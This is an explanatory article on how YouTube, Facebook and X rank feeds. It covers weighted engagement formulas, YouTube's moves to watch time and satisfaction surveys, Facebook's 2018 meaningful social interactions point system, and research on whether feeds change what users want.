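# Platforms that replaced raw engagement with surveyed satisfaction and long-term value

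## How feeds are ranked, and what it means for a feed to change a person

Feed ranking is how platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and X automatically choose which videos or posts to show each person, and in what order. A ranking system predicts how a person will respond to each item and puts the items with the best predictions first. For years the responses that counted most were clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, which the industry calls engagement. From 2012 on, several large platforms shifted part of that weight to other measures. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, and later to "valued watch time", the time people spend on videos they rate highly or probably would. In 2018 Facebook adopted a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI), which gives points for likes, reactions, comments and shares. Both companies also began to use survey answers in ranking.

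Critics had complained that engagement is a poor guide to what people want, and some also worried that feeds change what people want. The new signals are clearly relevant to the first complaint. It is harder to say whether they did anything about the second, and the firms seldom measured this.

### From a thousand posts to one score

Facebook's engineers explain how they rank posts in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), using an imaginary user named Juan. When Juan opens the app, more than a thousand posts from his friends, groups and pages are waiting. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, larger models score each one, and a last pass adjusts the order so that Juan does not get several videos in a row.

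The scoring uses prediction models, each of which estimates how a particular person will respond to a post in one respect. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says in its public account of the feed that it uses more than 100 of them. They predict whether the person will comment, how long they will watch, and whether they would call the post "worth your time" in a survey. A predicted angry reaction, hide or report moves the post down.

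The predictions often disagree. In the engineers' example, Juan is more likely to like his friend Saanvi's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. To get a single order out of this, a platform uses a ranking formula, which is at its core a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the platform sets. In this example, a like has a weight of 1, and the probabilities for Juan's two posts are invented.

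| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 2 | Score if a comment weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running video | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Milky Way article | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The video ranks first at the lower comment weight and the article at the higher one, with the switch at a weight of exactly 6. Juan's tastes and the posts are the same in both columns. A survey prediction enters the sum like any other term. If Juan has a 0.4 chance of calling the video worth his time and a 0.7 chance of saying the same of the article, a survey weight of 0.3 is enough to put the article first, even with the comment weight back at 2.

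X published the code of its "For You" feed in August 2026 with the weights included, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cites a TechCrunch report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reading of that code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, so one report does not cancel out 468 likes. Reports are very rare. A one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, and a one-in-5,000 chance of a report subtracts about 0.047. X then adjusts the total, for instance by multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

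The weights also change a good deal. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user named Mick, a like on X had a weight of 0.708 by early December 2026. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Mick also found that the public code leaves out at least one switch, so the live feed may not match it exactly.

### What goes into the formula, and what stays outside

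The most useful inventory of these signals is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. It defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, including time spent watching or looking. A quality score, such as one for spam or "informativeness", is attached to the item and is the same for every viewer. Paid raters assign some of these scores and trained classifiers assign others.

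Surveys come in two kinds. In an item-level survey, platforms ask a small random sample of users about one item, such as "is this item worth your time?" This has an advantage over counting likes, because a minority of very active users produces most of the likes. A user-level survey covers a person's overall experience or attitudes, such as satisfaction with the platform, harassment in the past week, or general well-being. Platforms can use item-level answers to train a model that predicts answers for millions of other person-and-item pairs. An answer about someone's well-being isn't tied to any item, so there is no obvious way to rank items with it. Platforms also get feedback from user controls, such as "see less like this" or blocking an account, though at most platforms only a few percent of users use them.

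Retention is whether and how often people come back, which firms count as daily or monthly active users or as sessions. It explains why platforms began ranking by engagement. Twitter kept some users on a mostly chronological feed from 2016, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than people with the ranked feed. In a Facebook experiment in 2018, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days of a semi-chronological feed and was still falling when the test ended. Neither result isolates the effect of engagement predictions, since the ordinary ranked feeds contained many other terms. But they leave little doubt about the commercial case for ranking by engagement. Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organizers, saw a case for users too, arguing in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably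 getting something out of it.

### Four things "optimize" can mean

Platforms measure the effects of a change with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the two groups. Most of these tests last a week or two. To detect slower effects, platforms keep a holdout group of users (Cunningham and colleagues say "holdback") on the old system for much longer.

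The long-term effect of a ranking change can be the opposite of its short-term effect. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, which penalized clickbait and ad-heavy pages less. After a month, those users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A firm that looked only at the first month would have concluded that its quality terms reduced activity without any benefit.

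So when somebody says that a platform "optimizes" for something, it is worth asking where. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Level | What the firm uses it for | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Judging the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, views of rule-breaking content |
| Holdout goal | Judging a team's changes over 6 to 12 months, against users who did not get them | Differences in posts seen, daily active users, quality |
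| Launch test | Deciding after 1 to 2 weeks whether to release a change | Differences in clicks, posts seen, quality |
| Ranking formula | Ordering items for one person | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A firm can add a survey to its ranking formula, at the bottom of this table, without changing its company goal, at the top. Suppose a firm's goal is daily active users. It adds a "worth your time" prediction to the formula and sees clicks dip in the launch test, but after nine months more people return each day than in the holdout group, so it keeps the survey term. If daily users had fallen, it would have had every reason to shrink or drop the term, however highly people rated the posts. While it uses the term, the firm can truthfully say that it ranks by what people tell it they value, but it keeps the term on condition that it serves retention. At the workshop, several platforms said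 that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys of theirs were not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence either way.

Surveys can also affect ranking indirectly. Lada and colleagues write that Facebook uses survey answers to learn which actions people find meaningful, and takes its predictions into account accordingly. The survey answers help to set the weights on likes and comments, so a formula that contains only engagement terms may still be shaped by surveys, and a reader couldn't tell this from a published list of weights.

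### Mismeasured wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the first complaint about engagement with a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who goes only by what people eat can't tell whether to refill the bowl, and may make things worse by doing so.

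Their model puts this into a form one can calculate with. It splits a visitor into an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2". With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the visitor moves straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. It follows that a visit contains on average 1/(1−q) items that are worth something to system 2, and then another p/(1−p) that are worth nothing, which the visitor consumes on impulse. The expected net benefit of a visit is

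(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, which are again invented numbers. With no impulsive pull, the average visit is five items long and the net benefit is 2.5. If p rises to 0.5, the visit grows to six items and the benefit drops to 1.5. At p = 0.7, the visit is over seven items long and the benefit is close to zero. At p = 0.75, the benefit is negative, and a visitor who anticipates this stops visiting. An engineer watching session length would have seen steady improvement until the user quit.

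In this model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of value than session length, which supports Stray's position. Return visits are still coarse evidence, because the visitor at p = 0.7 keeps coming back but gets almost no value. The argument also assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, a premise Kleinberg and colleagues state openly.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and others that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts in line with them. This doesn't quite prove that people got posts they didn't want, since people can want to read things they disagree with. But it fits the findings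 of *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), in which Americans aged 18 to 24 said that they cared about quality but the algorithm prioritized engagement.

### Changed wants

The potato-chip model treats the visitor's preferences, and so the values of v and q, as fixed. The only problem is that the platform misreads them. The second complaint is about feeds that change the preferences themselves.

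Induced preference change is the difference between what a person wants now and what they would have wanted now without the feed. Comparing the person before and after using the feed doesn't measure this, because people's wants change anyway. Someone who signs up for a marathon in spring will want running videos by summer whatever a platform does, and a before-and-after comparison would count that change as an effect of the feed.

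Nobody can observe that second state for an individual. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, approximate it with a feed that picks items at random, and call the changes that would occur under it "natural preference shifts". They acknowledge that this is a rough stand-in. Their ideal baseline was a person who could survey all available content unaided, and a random feed still selects what the person sees. Random assignment gives a better estimate for groups, provided that one group really goes without the feed. The usual holdout group keeps the old feed, so a comparison with it can show only whether the new ranking changes people more or less than the old one did. Even that requires measuring what people in both groups want.

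Behavior is a poor measure of whether a feed has changed what a person wants. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users' engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence suggested that the recommender was a cause, because it had learned from what people did during the campaign and filled their feeds differently. Their habits on the platform had changed lastingly, but their wants may have been much the same as before.

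A better measure of value directly answers the first complaint. If people regret certain videos and say so, a survey term will push those videos down, and people may well rate the feed higher. The survey term might also reduce induced change, if the regretted videos were causing it. It might equally have no effect on induced change, because a survey records what people want when they answer, including any wants the feed has given them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the underlying difficulty as a choice between serving people's past, present or future preferences when those preferences change.

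Reform proposals tend to leave that choice open. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* calls for feeds to serve "long-term user value", meaning people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences. This addresses the potato-chip problem well, but a feed can shape deliberative preferences too. The institute's *Better Feeds* guidelines also recommend continuous holdout experiments of 12 months or longer, with public results and independent audits. These experiments could measure induced change if they included questions about what people want. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

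## YouTube from clicks to watch time to satisfaction, 2011 to 2017

In February 2011 the engineer Cristos Goodrow moved from Google's product search to YouTube to run search and recommendations. His new team cared most about views, and machine learning had made it very good at getting them. Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) that the surge in views felt like a success until the team studied viewers' behavior and found that many were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

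### Why clicks failed

Misleading thumbnails explain a good part of this. A boxing fan looking for a recent fight would click on a picture of the knockout punch and get a man in his living room talking about it. So the fan tried another video, and perhaps another after that. Goodrow gives a similar example about tennis in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, his 2021 post for YouTube. Suppose a fan opens three videos of people discussing a Wimbledon match, leaves each after ten seconds, and then watches footage of the match for 20 minutes. All four videos did equally well if judged by clicks. The fan also produced four views where a better recommendation would have produced one, so up to a point bad recommendations increased views.

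Some video makers profited from this. The "Reply Girls" copied the tags of popular videos to fool the recommendation system and used thumbnails showing cleavage to attract clicks. In a radio interview at the time of the 2012 change, Goodrow told WNYC Studios that YouTube would now favor videos people watched over those they merely clicked on. He compared ranking by clicks to a camera salesperson recommending whatever most customers buy. It would be better, he said, if customers told the store afterwards how much they liked the camera. His analogy is a better argument for surveys, which YouTube brought into its recommendations a few years later, than for watch time, which is like recording only how long customers used the camera.

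### The switch to watch time

Goodrow had proposed the change in September 2011, in an email to YouTube's leaders with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He recounts this in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). To persuade his colleagues, he described a hypothetical user who searches YouTube for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute, while another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie one. People from Google Search wanted to put the short video first, since the user presumably had an event to get to. Goodrow wanted the long one first, because he saw YouTube's job as keeping people "engaged and hanging out with us". He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video, or even two minutes of it, than all of a one-minute video.

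If that is true by definition, there is no need to ask viewers. But someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after two minutes may be bored or may have had to leave, and Goodrow's rule ranks their experience above that of someone who learned the knot and left sooner. Kleinberg and colleagues' party host makes the same mistake with the potato chips.

Watch time was still much better than clicks at exposing a misleading thumbnail. In the Wimbledon example, the viewer watches each of the three discussion videos for ten seconds and the match for 20 minutes.

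Goodrow needed six months to win the argument. YouTube's creators and staff were used to following views, and the change would also reduce revenue, at least at first, because YouTube showed ads only before videos and fewer views meant fewer ads. YouTube switched to watch time on March 15, 2012, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that people were very upset.

YouTube explained the new system to creators that August, in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It chose suggestions to increase the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including time spent on later videos. Some creators had been making their videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others had been making theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might not work, because it was looking at how a video contributed to the whole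 viewing session. This was a slightly longer view than scoring each video on its own, but it didn't account for anything after the session, such as whether viewers were glad the next day that they had watched.

The switch worked by YouTube's own measures. Goodrow said that just as many people visited the site as before and that watch time rose significantly. Business Insider, citing AdWeek, reported that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier, though that comparison also includes the effects of YouTube's other changes during the year. Goodrow told Businessworld that the increase in watch time was YouTube's second largest, after the one that followed its move to Google's search technology. Most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. Some of the people who made them called Goodrow to say that YouTube was broken. One had quit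 his job to make such videos and said he would no longer be able to pay his mortgage.

Viewers probably lost little when those views disappeared, since many had been failed attempts to find something else. How much they gained is less clear. In its 2012 post, YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were "happier with the content they've found", but gave no separate evidence. A rise in return visits would have been better evidence, but Goodrow says the number of visits held steady while each one got longer. Cunningham and colleagues credit the switch with a long-term increase in retention, citing Goodrow's 2021 post. In that post, Goodrow reports that views fell and that the company believed it was delivering more value, but he doesn't mention retention.

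### A billion hours a day

Watch time soon became a company goal as well as a part of the ranking. At a leadership meeting in November 2012, YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at that point. Goodrow told his boss that he would resign if YouTube missed it.

From then on, he says in Doerr's book, YouTube measured how everything it did affected watch time. His engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2%, and in 2016 they found around 150 such small gains. At exactly 0.2% each, these would together have raised watch time by about 35%. YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours that fall. Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, says in the same book that the goal was "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else", and that she feared it could do harm if nobody managed it properly.

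YouTube now used watch time in its ranking formula, in its tests of new features, and as its company-wide goal. A change that left people as happy after half an hour of viewing as they had been after an hour would have looked like a serious failure in all three places.

### The tabloid test

YouTube did make some changes that it expected to reduce watch time. One was to stop recommending what Goodrow calls "trashy, tabloid-style videos". His example is "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. He says in Doerr's book that watch time was down half a percent three weeks later. YouTube stood by the decision because it thought the viewer's experience was better, and after three months watch time had recovered and then increased. Cunningham and colleagues describe the increase as relative to a holdout group.

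Goodrow tells it differently in his 2021 post. He dates the demotion to 2015 and reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. He doesn't mention the loss at three weeks. He was arguing that borderline content does not get the most engagement, and the early loss would have complicated that argument because it suggests that for the first few weeks people did watch more when YouTube recommended the tabloid videos.

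Both accounts can be true if watch time went from half a percent below the comparison group to half a percent above it. Still, the same person gave the same figure with opposite signs, which is a reason for some caution, and YouTube has not published the size of the groups or the margin of error. The direction of the longer-term result is more reliable because it is the same in both accounts.

The loss at three weeks shows why the length of a test matters. If YouTube had decided after the usual week or two, on watch time alone, it would probably have concluded that the tabloid videos were worth keeping. A loss of half a percent was large at a company where engineers were chasing gains of 0.2%. YouTube kept the demotion running while it appeared to fail because people there had decided on other grounds that the videos were bad for viewers. Even three months can be too short, as Facebook's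 two-year test of its quality terms showed.

Goodrow says watch time recovered because people "sought out more satisfying content" once the gruesome videos were harder to find. He may be right, but total watch time can't confirm it. Viewers may have wanted better videos all along and needed a few weeks to find them. Or the recommender may have needed that time to learn from new viewing habits what to offer instead. Some people may also have lost their taste for tabloid videos once they stopped seeing them every day. That would be an induced preference change, and many people would call it a good one. To find out, YouTube would have had to ask people in both groups what they wanted to watch.

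### Asking viewers what they thought

By the time YouTube reached its billion hours, its engineers had doubts about using watch time as a measure. Goodrow gave an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast, after almost nine years at YouTube. He had once flipped through television channels late at night and ended up watching *Under Siege 2*. If asked the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book. A system that went by watch time would have counted the evening as a success and looked for similar films.

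YouTube responded by surveying viewers afterwards and using their answers in ranking. Sources disagree on when this began. Wojcicki says in Doerr's book that YouTube began factoring satisfaction into recommendations "as early as 2015", while a company spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) it was 2016. The fullest account, a November 2017 Reuters report carried by Arab News, dates the new feature to January 2017. YouTube may have introduced it in stages.

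According to that report, YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users. In one version of the survey, users rated a video they had watched in the past week as "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube used the answers to predict which videos other people would place among the best they had seen recently, and promoted those. Its later measure, valued watch time, used ratings of one to five stars.

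The delay between watching and answering is important because someone who answers a day or a week later has had a chance to regret watching. A click records what somebody wants at that moment, and watch time records whether they stayed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, YouTube was now measuring system 2 preferences.

YouTube also gave less weight to "thumbs up" and "thumbs down", on the grounds that people mean different things by them. Goodrow described the same difficulty with the subscribe button on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When YouTube asked people who watched a few channels constantly why they had never subscribed, some said they couldn't afford it, though subscribing is free. Others had subscribed to channels they never watched, to give the creator "a high five". A survey answer has a more definite meaning than a thumbs up or a subscription. *Continuing our work to improve recommendations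 on YouTube* (2019) still listed likes and dislikes among YouTube's measures of satisfaction, next to surveys and "time well spent".

### What the engineers were trying to fix

Jim McFadden, who worked on recommendations with Goodrow, told Reuters that the idea came to him after he watched some particularly good videos, including a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He could tell the speech was good, but, he said, "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". He also worried that too many people felt the hours they spent each night on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials were a waste.

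YouTube's 2019 post gives a simpler motive, viewers' frustration with clickbait. The two motives are broadly compatible, because in each case the platform had mistaken what people did for what they valued. A survey is a sensible way to find out what they value.

Neither McFadden nor Goodrow spoke of preventing recommendations from changing what people want, and Goodrow seems to have regarded some such change as part of the service. He told Fridman that his team had worked for eight years on getting people who watch one thing to try something else they might like. A random video was very unlikely to lead to a new interest, so YouTube grouped videos into clusters and measured how often people who watched one cluster also watched another, quite different one. If many science viewers liked jazz, it might occasionally recommend a jazz video to someone who had only watched science. Goodrow also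 said that two channels had had a "very profound and positive impact" on his older daughter's character.

Librarians and teachers also give people new interests, and there is nothing sinister in that. But a company that wants its recommendations to do this has to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and a satisfaction survey is a poor tool for that because people answer it according to the tastes they have now. The science viewer who has come to love jazz will give the jazz videos five stars, and someone who has developed a taste they would once have been sorry to acquire will rate the videos that match it just as highly.

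Even with the survey, YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time, which determined how many ads it could sell, Reuters reported. Recommendations accounted for 70% of that time, up from 40% in early 2014. In February 2017, about a month after the satisfaction feature arrived, Goodrow celebrated the billion hours in a post called *You know what's cool? A billion hours*, which described people "rewarding their curiosity" and discovering great music. There are also signs of a gradual shift among the company's leaders. In an undated interview published by Think with Google, a YouTube researcher said the company was starting to treat satisfaction as a measure of success for its products, its ads and "even our algorithms". But Fortune reported that by April 2019 YouTube had still not settled how a proposed companywide metric called "quality watch time" would work.

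YouTube was quick to talk about the 20% fall in views in 2012, but it has said much less about what it lost or gained from the satisfaction change. It did not tell Reuters how individual videos scored in the survey. Outsiders can't tell how much the survey changed the recommendations, or whether people regretted less of the time they spent watching as a result.

### Satisfied with a hoax

A viewer can be very satisfied with a false video. If someone told YouTube that a film claiming the moon landing was faked was among the best they had watched that week, the system would recommend that film and similar ones more widely. When Reuters raised this with Goodrow, he accepted it and said he would have loved it if the survey had pushed such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things".

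Jacob Groshek, who studied social media at Boston University, told Reuters that besides the danger of people isolating themselves, recommendations could strengthen flawed views they already held. The survey was poorly suited to detecting such an effect on beliefs, because someone who has believed for years that the landing was faked and someone just persuaded by a string of recommendations can both honestly answer "one of the best".

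Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's recommendations and left Google in 2013, was blunter. "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth," he said. Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of YouTube's parent company Alphabet, had recently argued that filter bubbles would persist until society collectively decided that people should see content from others unlike them. Chaslot didn't accept that YouTube had to wait for that. He said it could run more experiments or give researchers data about what it recommended, but he expected it to do neither until public anger became severe or its existing methods began to hurt watch time.

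YouTube told Reuters that it already gave well-known news organizations more prominence in searches on trending topics, and that it planned to do something similar for science videos in 2018. In 2019 it began demoting borderline videos based on human raters' judgments, regardless of how satisfied viewers said they were.

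## How Facebook defined meaningful social interactions, 2017 to 2018

Facebook was asking people to rate individual posts around the time YouTube began surveying its viewers. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) describes a survey that asked tens of thousands of Facebook users a day to rate posts from one to five stars in answer to the question "how much did you want to see this story in your ..." Facebook then began ranking posts by both the predicted chance that a person would want to see the post near the top and the predicted chance that they would like, click, share or comment on it. The engineers reasoned that people may be glad to see a post without interacting with it.

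Less than two years later, Facebook made meaningful social interactions (MSI) the goal of its feed. It again used surveys, but asked people about the likes, comments and shares they exchanged rather than the posts they saw.

### The announcement

According to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced on January 11, 2018 that his product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Watching videos or reading news on Facebook was too often "just a passive experience", he wrote. People would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands, but just as many ads. He expected the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the change would be good for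 the business in the long run.

The head of News Feed, Mosseri (2018), wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to interact with friends about and show those posts higher up. He gave three examples: a friend seeking advice, a friend asking for travel recommendations, and a news article or video "prompting lots of discussion". Pages whose posts rarely drew reactions or comments would lose the most reach. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

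Mosseri's third example doesn't fit well with the other two. Showing more posts from friends can conflict with showing more posts that get people talking. A cousin's vacation photo may get four likes and no conversation, while a newspaper's post about immigration gets hundreds of comments from people who have never met.

### Two reasons for wanting more conversation

Facebook had made its case publicly a month earlier in *Hard Questions* (2017), in which two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In one experiment, students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood that evening than students assigned to post there or talk to friends. In another study, which Facebook ran with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages and comments said they felt better supported,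 less depressed and less lonely. The improvements were larger when they talked with close friends. Broadcasting status updates wasn't enough without one-on-one interaction.

These two studies are reasonable evidence that talking to friends is better for people than scrolling past their posts, although only the first assigned people at random. They are weaker evidence for a feed that rewards interaction in general. The same post cites a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, and none of the research it describes looked at long arguments among strangers. If Facebook had followed this research closely, it would have given most weight to who was talking to whom.

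Facebook also made the change because engagement was falling, a reason it didn't publicize. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents that several news organizations reported on. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, such as a paragraph and photo about the death of a pet dog, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. The company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Its teams suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem, but a data scientist later wrote that they "never really figured out why metrics declined".

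The two motives are compatible, and some employees clearly held both. In an internal training video, one of them spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. But the internal motive makes Zuckerberg's announcement sound less like a sacrifice. He was prepared to give up viewing time, which brings in ad revenue, but he hoped to get more comments and posts in return, and those are engagement too. Mosseri told CNN at the time that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing" time and undervaluing meaningful interactions, which is probably the fairest short description of the change.

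The motives also require different tests. Facebook could find out whether the new feed had reversed the decline in posting just by counting posts, but it would have to ask people how they were doing to find out whether the feed was better for their well-being.

### Setting the weights in a month

The News Feed team adopted its new goal in November 2017 and wanted a finished metric by the end of the year. An internal note of December 21 describes how the team developed the metric. *Social Media Feed Ranking Algorithms*, a set of conference tutorial slides by Piccardi and Saveski (2025), gives the note's title as "The story of deriving Meaningful Social Interactions metric weights". *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN Business article by Metz, has the fullest account of its contents. The question in the note was how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment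 "in a little over one month".

To define meaningful social interactions, Facebook relied partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

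Facebook also drew on experiments in which some posts got "a little more likes" and others "a little more comments". The team used the results to predict how many additional original posts people would write, given the likes, comments and reactions their earlier posts had received. If comments encouraged people to post again more than likes did, the team had a reason to give comments more points.

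So the weights combined what people said they valued with what got them to post. These may often agree, since a kind comment from a friend is pleasant to receive and encourages the recipient to post again. But someone whose post attracts an insulting comment may write three more posts in their own defense without finding any of it meaningful.

Facebook wanted its meaningful social interactions feed to change what users did, and it chose the weights partly for that purpose. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook had found a "virtuous cycle" in which interaction from friends led people to post more. They also describe experiments in which Facebook showed some people's posts more often to randomly chosen friends, then later checked whether the pairs were still in touch. One researcher hypothesized that Facebook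 could make relationships closer.

Most people would be happy to have closer friendships, so this may be fine. But MSI was never an attempt to make the feed influence people less. And no one can tell from a count of posts or messages whether people now wanted more contact with their friends or were just responding to more notifications.

Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the research seemed quite limited because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The survey also covered only people who give and receive feedback, while most people who see a post just read it. Facebook's older star-rating question was addressed to those readers.

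A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that a "significant amount of internal and external research" had led to MSI, and that the company ran three tests of it at different strengths before launch. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought such a switch needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". He pointed out that people in Myanmar used Facebook more to get news than to keep up with friends. A metric based on personal relationships makes less sense there, and a survey in five large countries might easily miss that.

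### What an interaction was worth

Metz gives these points from the note, which labels them as final for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report the same points except for events, where they list 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP. The two articles may draw on different versions of the scale. This discrepancy makes little difference to the feed as a whole, since people comment on posts far more often than they answer invitations.

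Whether an interaction counted as "significant" depended mostly on length. A comment qualified if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. By this rule, "You are a complete idiot" is significant, but "I am so sorry" is not because it has only four words. But Merrill and Oremus report that until 2020 even a comment consisting of a single period counted for 15 times as much as a like.

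The five points for emoji reactions date from 2017, when Facebook's ranking began counting each one as five likes. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows that a post made a stronger impression. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". All the reactions had the same weight, so an angry face counted as much as a heart. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to use the angry reaction on posts they disliked, which would have led Facebook to show them more posts like those.

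Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the two people's relationship. The multiplier was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points. A friend's like earned 1, assuming interactions between friends counted in full.

This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which people said the person mattered more than the type of interaction. The points vary by a factor of 30 across types of interaction, so the multiplier for the closest friends would have had to be 9 for relationships to make as large a difference.

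*Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a May 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee argued that ranking had changed what it meant to add somebody as a friend. Because the feed hid posts from friends whom a user found dull, adding them had almost no downside. The employee wrote that friending had once meant "I care about you" and now meant "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". Some colleagues disagreed. If the employee was right, many people whom Facebook counted as friends were not the close friends in the well-being research, and earlier ranking was partly responsible.

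### From points to a ranked feed

MSI as described so far counts things people have already done. Facebook can add up the points for everyone in a test and see whether a new version of the feed produces more interaction than the old one. But it needs predictions to decide where to put a post that Juan, the imaginary user from its engineers' example, hasn't seen yet.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together how this worked from Facebook's public statements and the Haugen documents. In his reconstruction, published as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the system starts from the usual weighted sum of predicted actions and then adjusts the total for how close the user is to the person who posted. Simplified, and using the launch points as weights, this comes to:

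score = [1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(significant comment) + …] × closeness

A 1% chance that Juan will write a significant comment adds as much to a post's score as a 30% chance that he will like it.

Narayanan points out that if a user prefers friends' posts to those of brands, a good prediction model will learn this from the user's behavior, so the formula shouldn't need to include closeness. He concludes that Facebook deliberately went against its own engagement predictions to favor posts from friends and family. It did so even if this somewhat reduced short-term engagement, in the hope of greater long-term satisfaction, which the ranking system couldn't measure. Closeness is therefore the part of MSI that owes most to the well-being research. The rest is a weighted count of engagement. Facebook's spokeswoman was right to say that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since the company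 had used likes, comments and shares in its ranking before.

Facebook didn't tell publishers the weights, but it told them enough to work out what kind of post they now needed. The audience specialist Ned Berke took notes on a Facebook webinar for news organizations, *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers* (2018). According to his notes, the company said that interactions between two people counted for more than those between a person and a page. Likes, reactions, comments and shares all counted as meaningful, including shares on Messenger, but tagging someone in a post did not. Publishers also learned that a share was one of the strongest signals.

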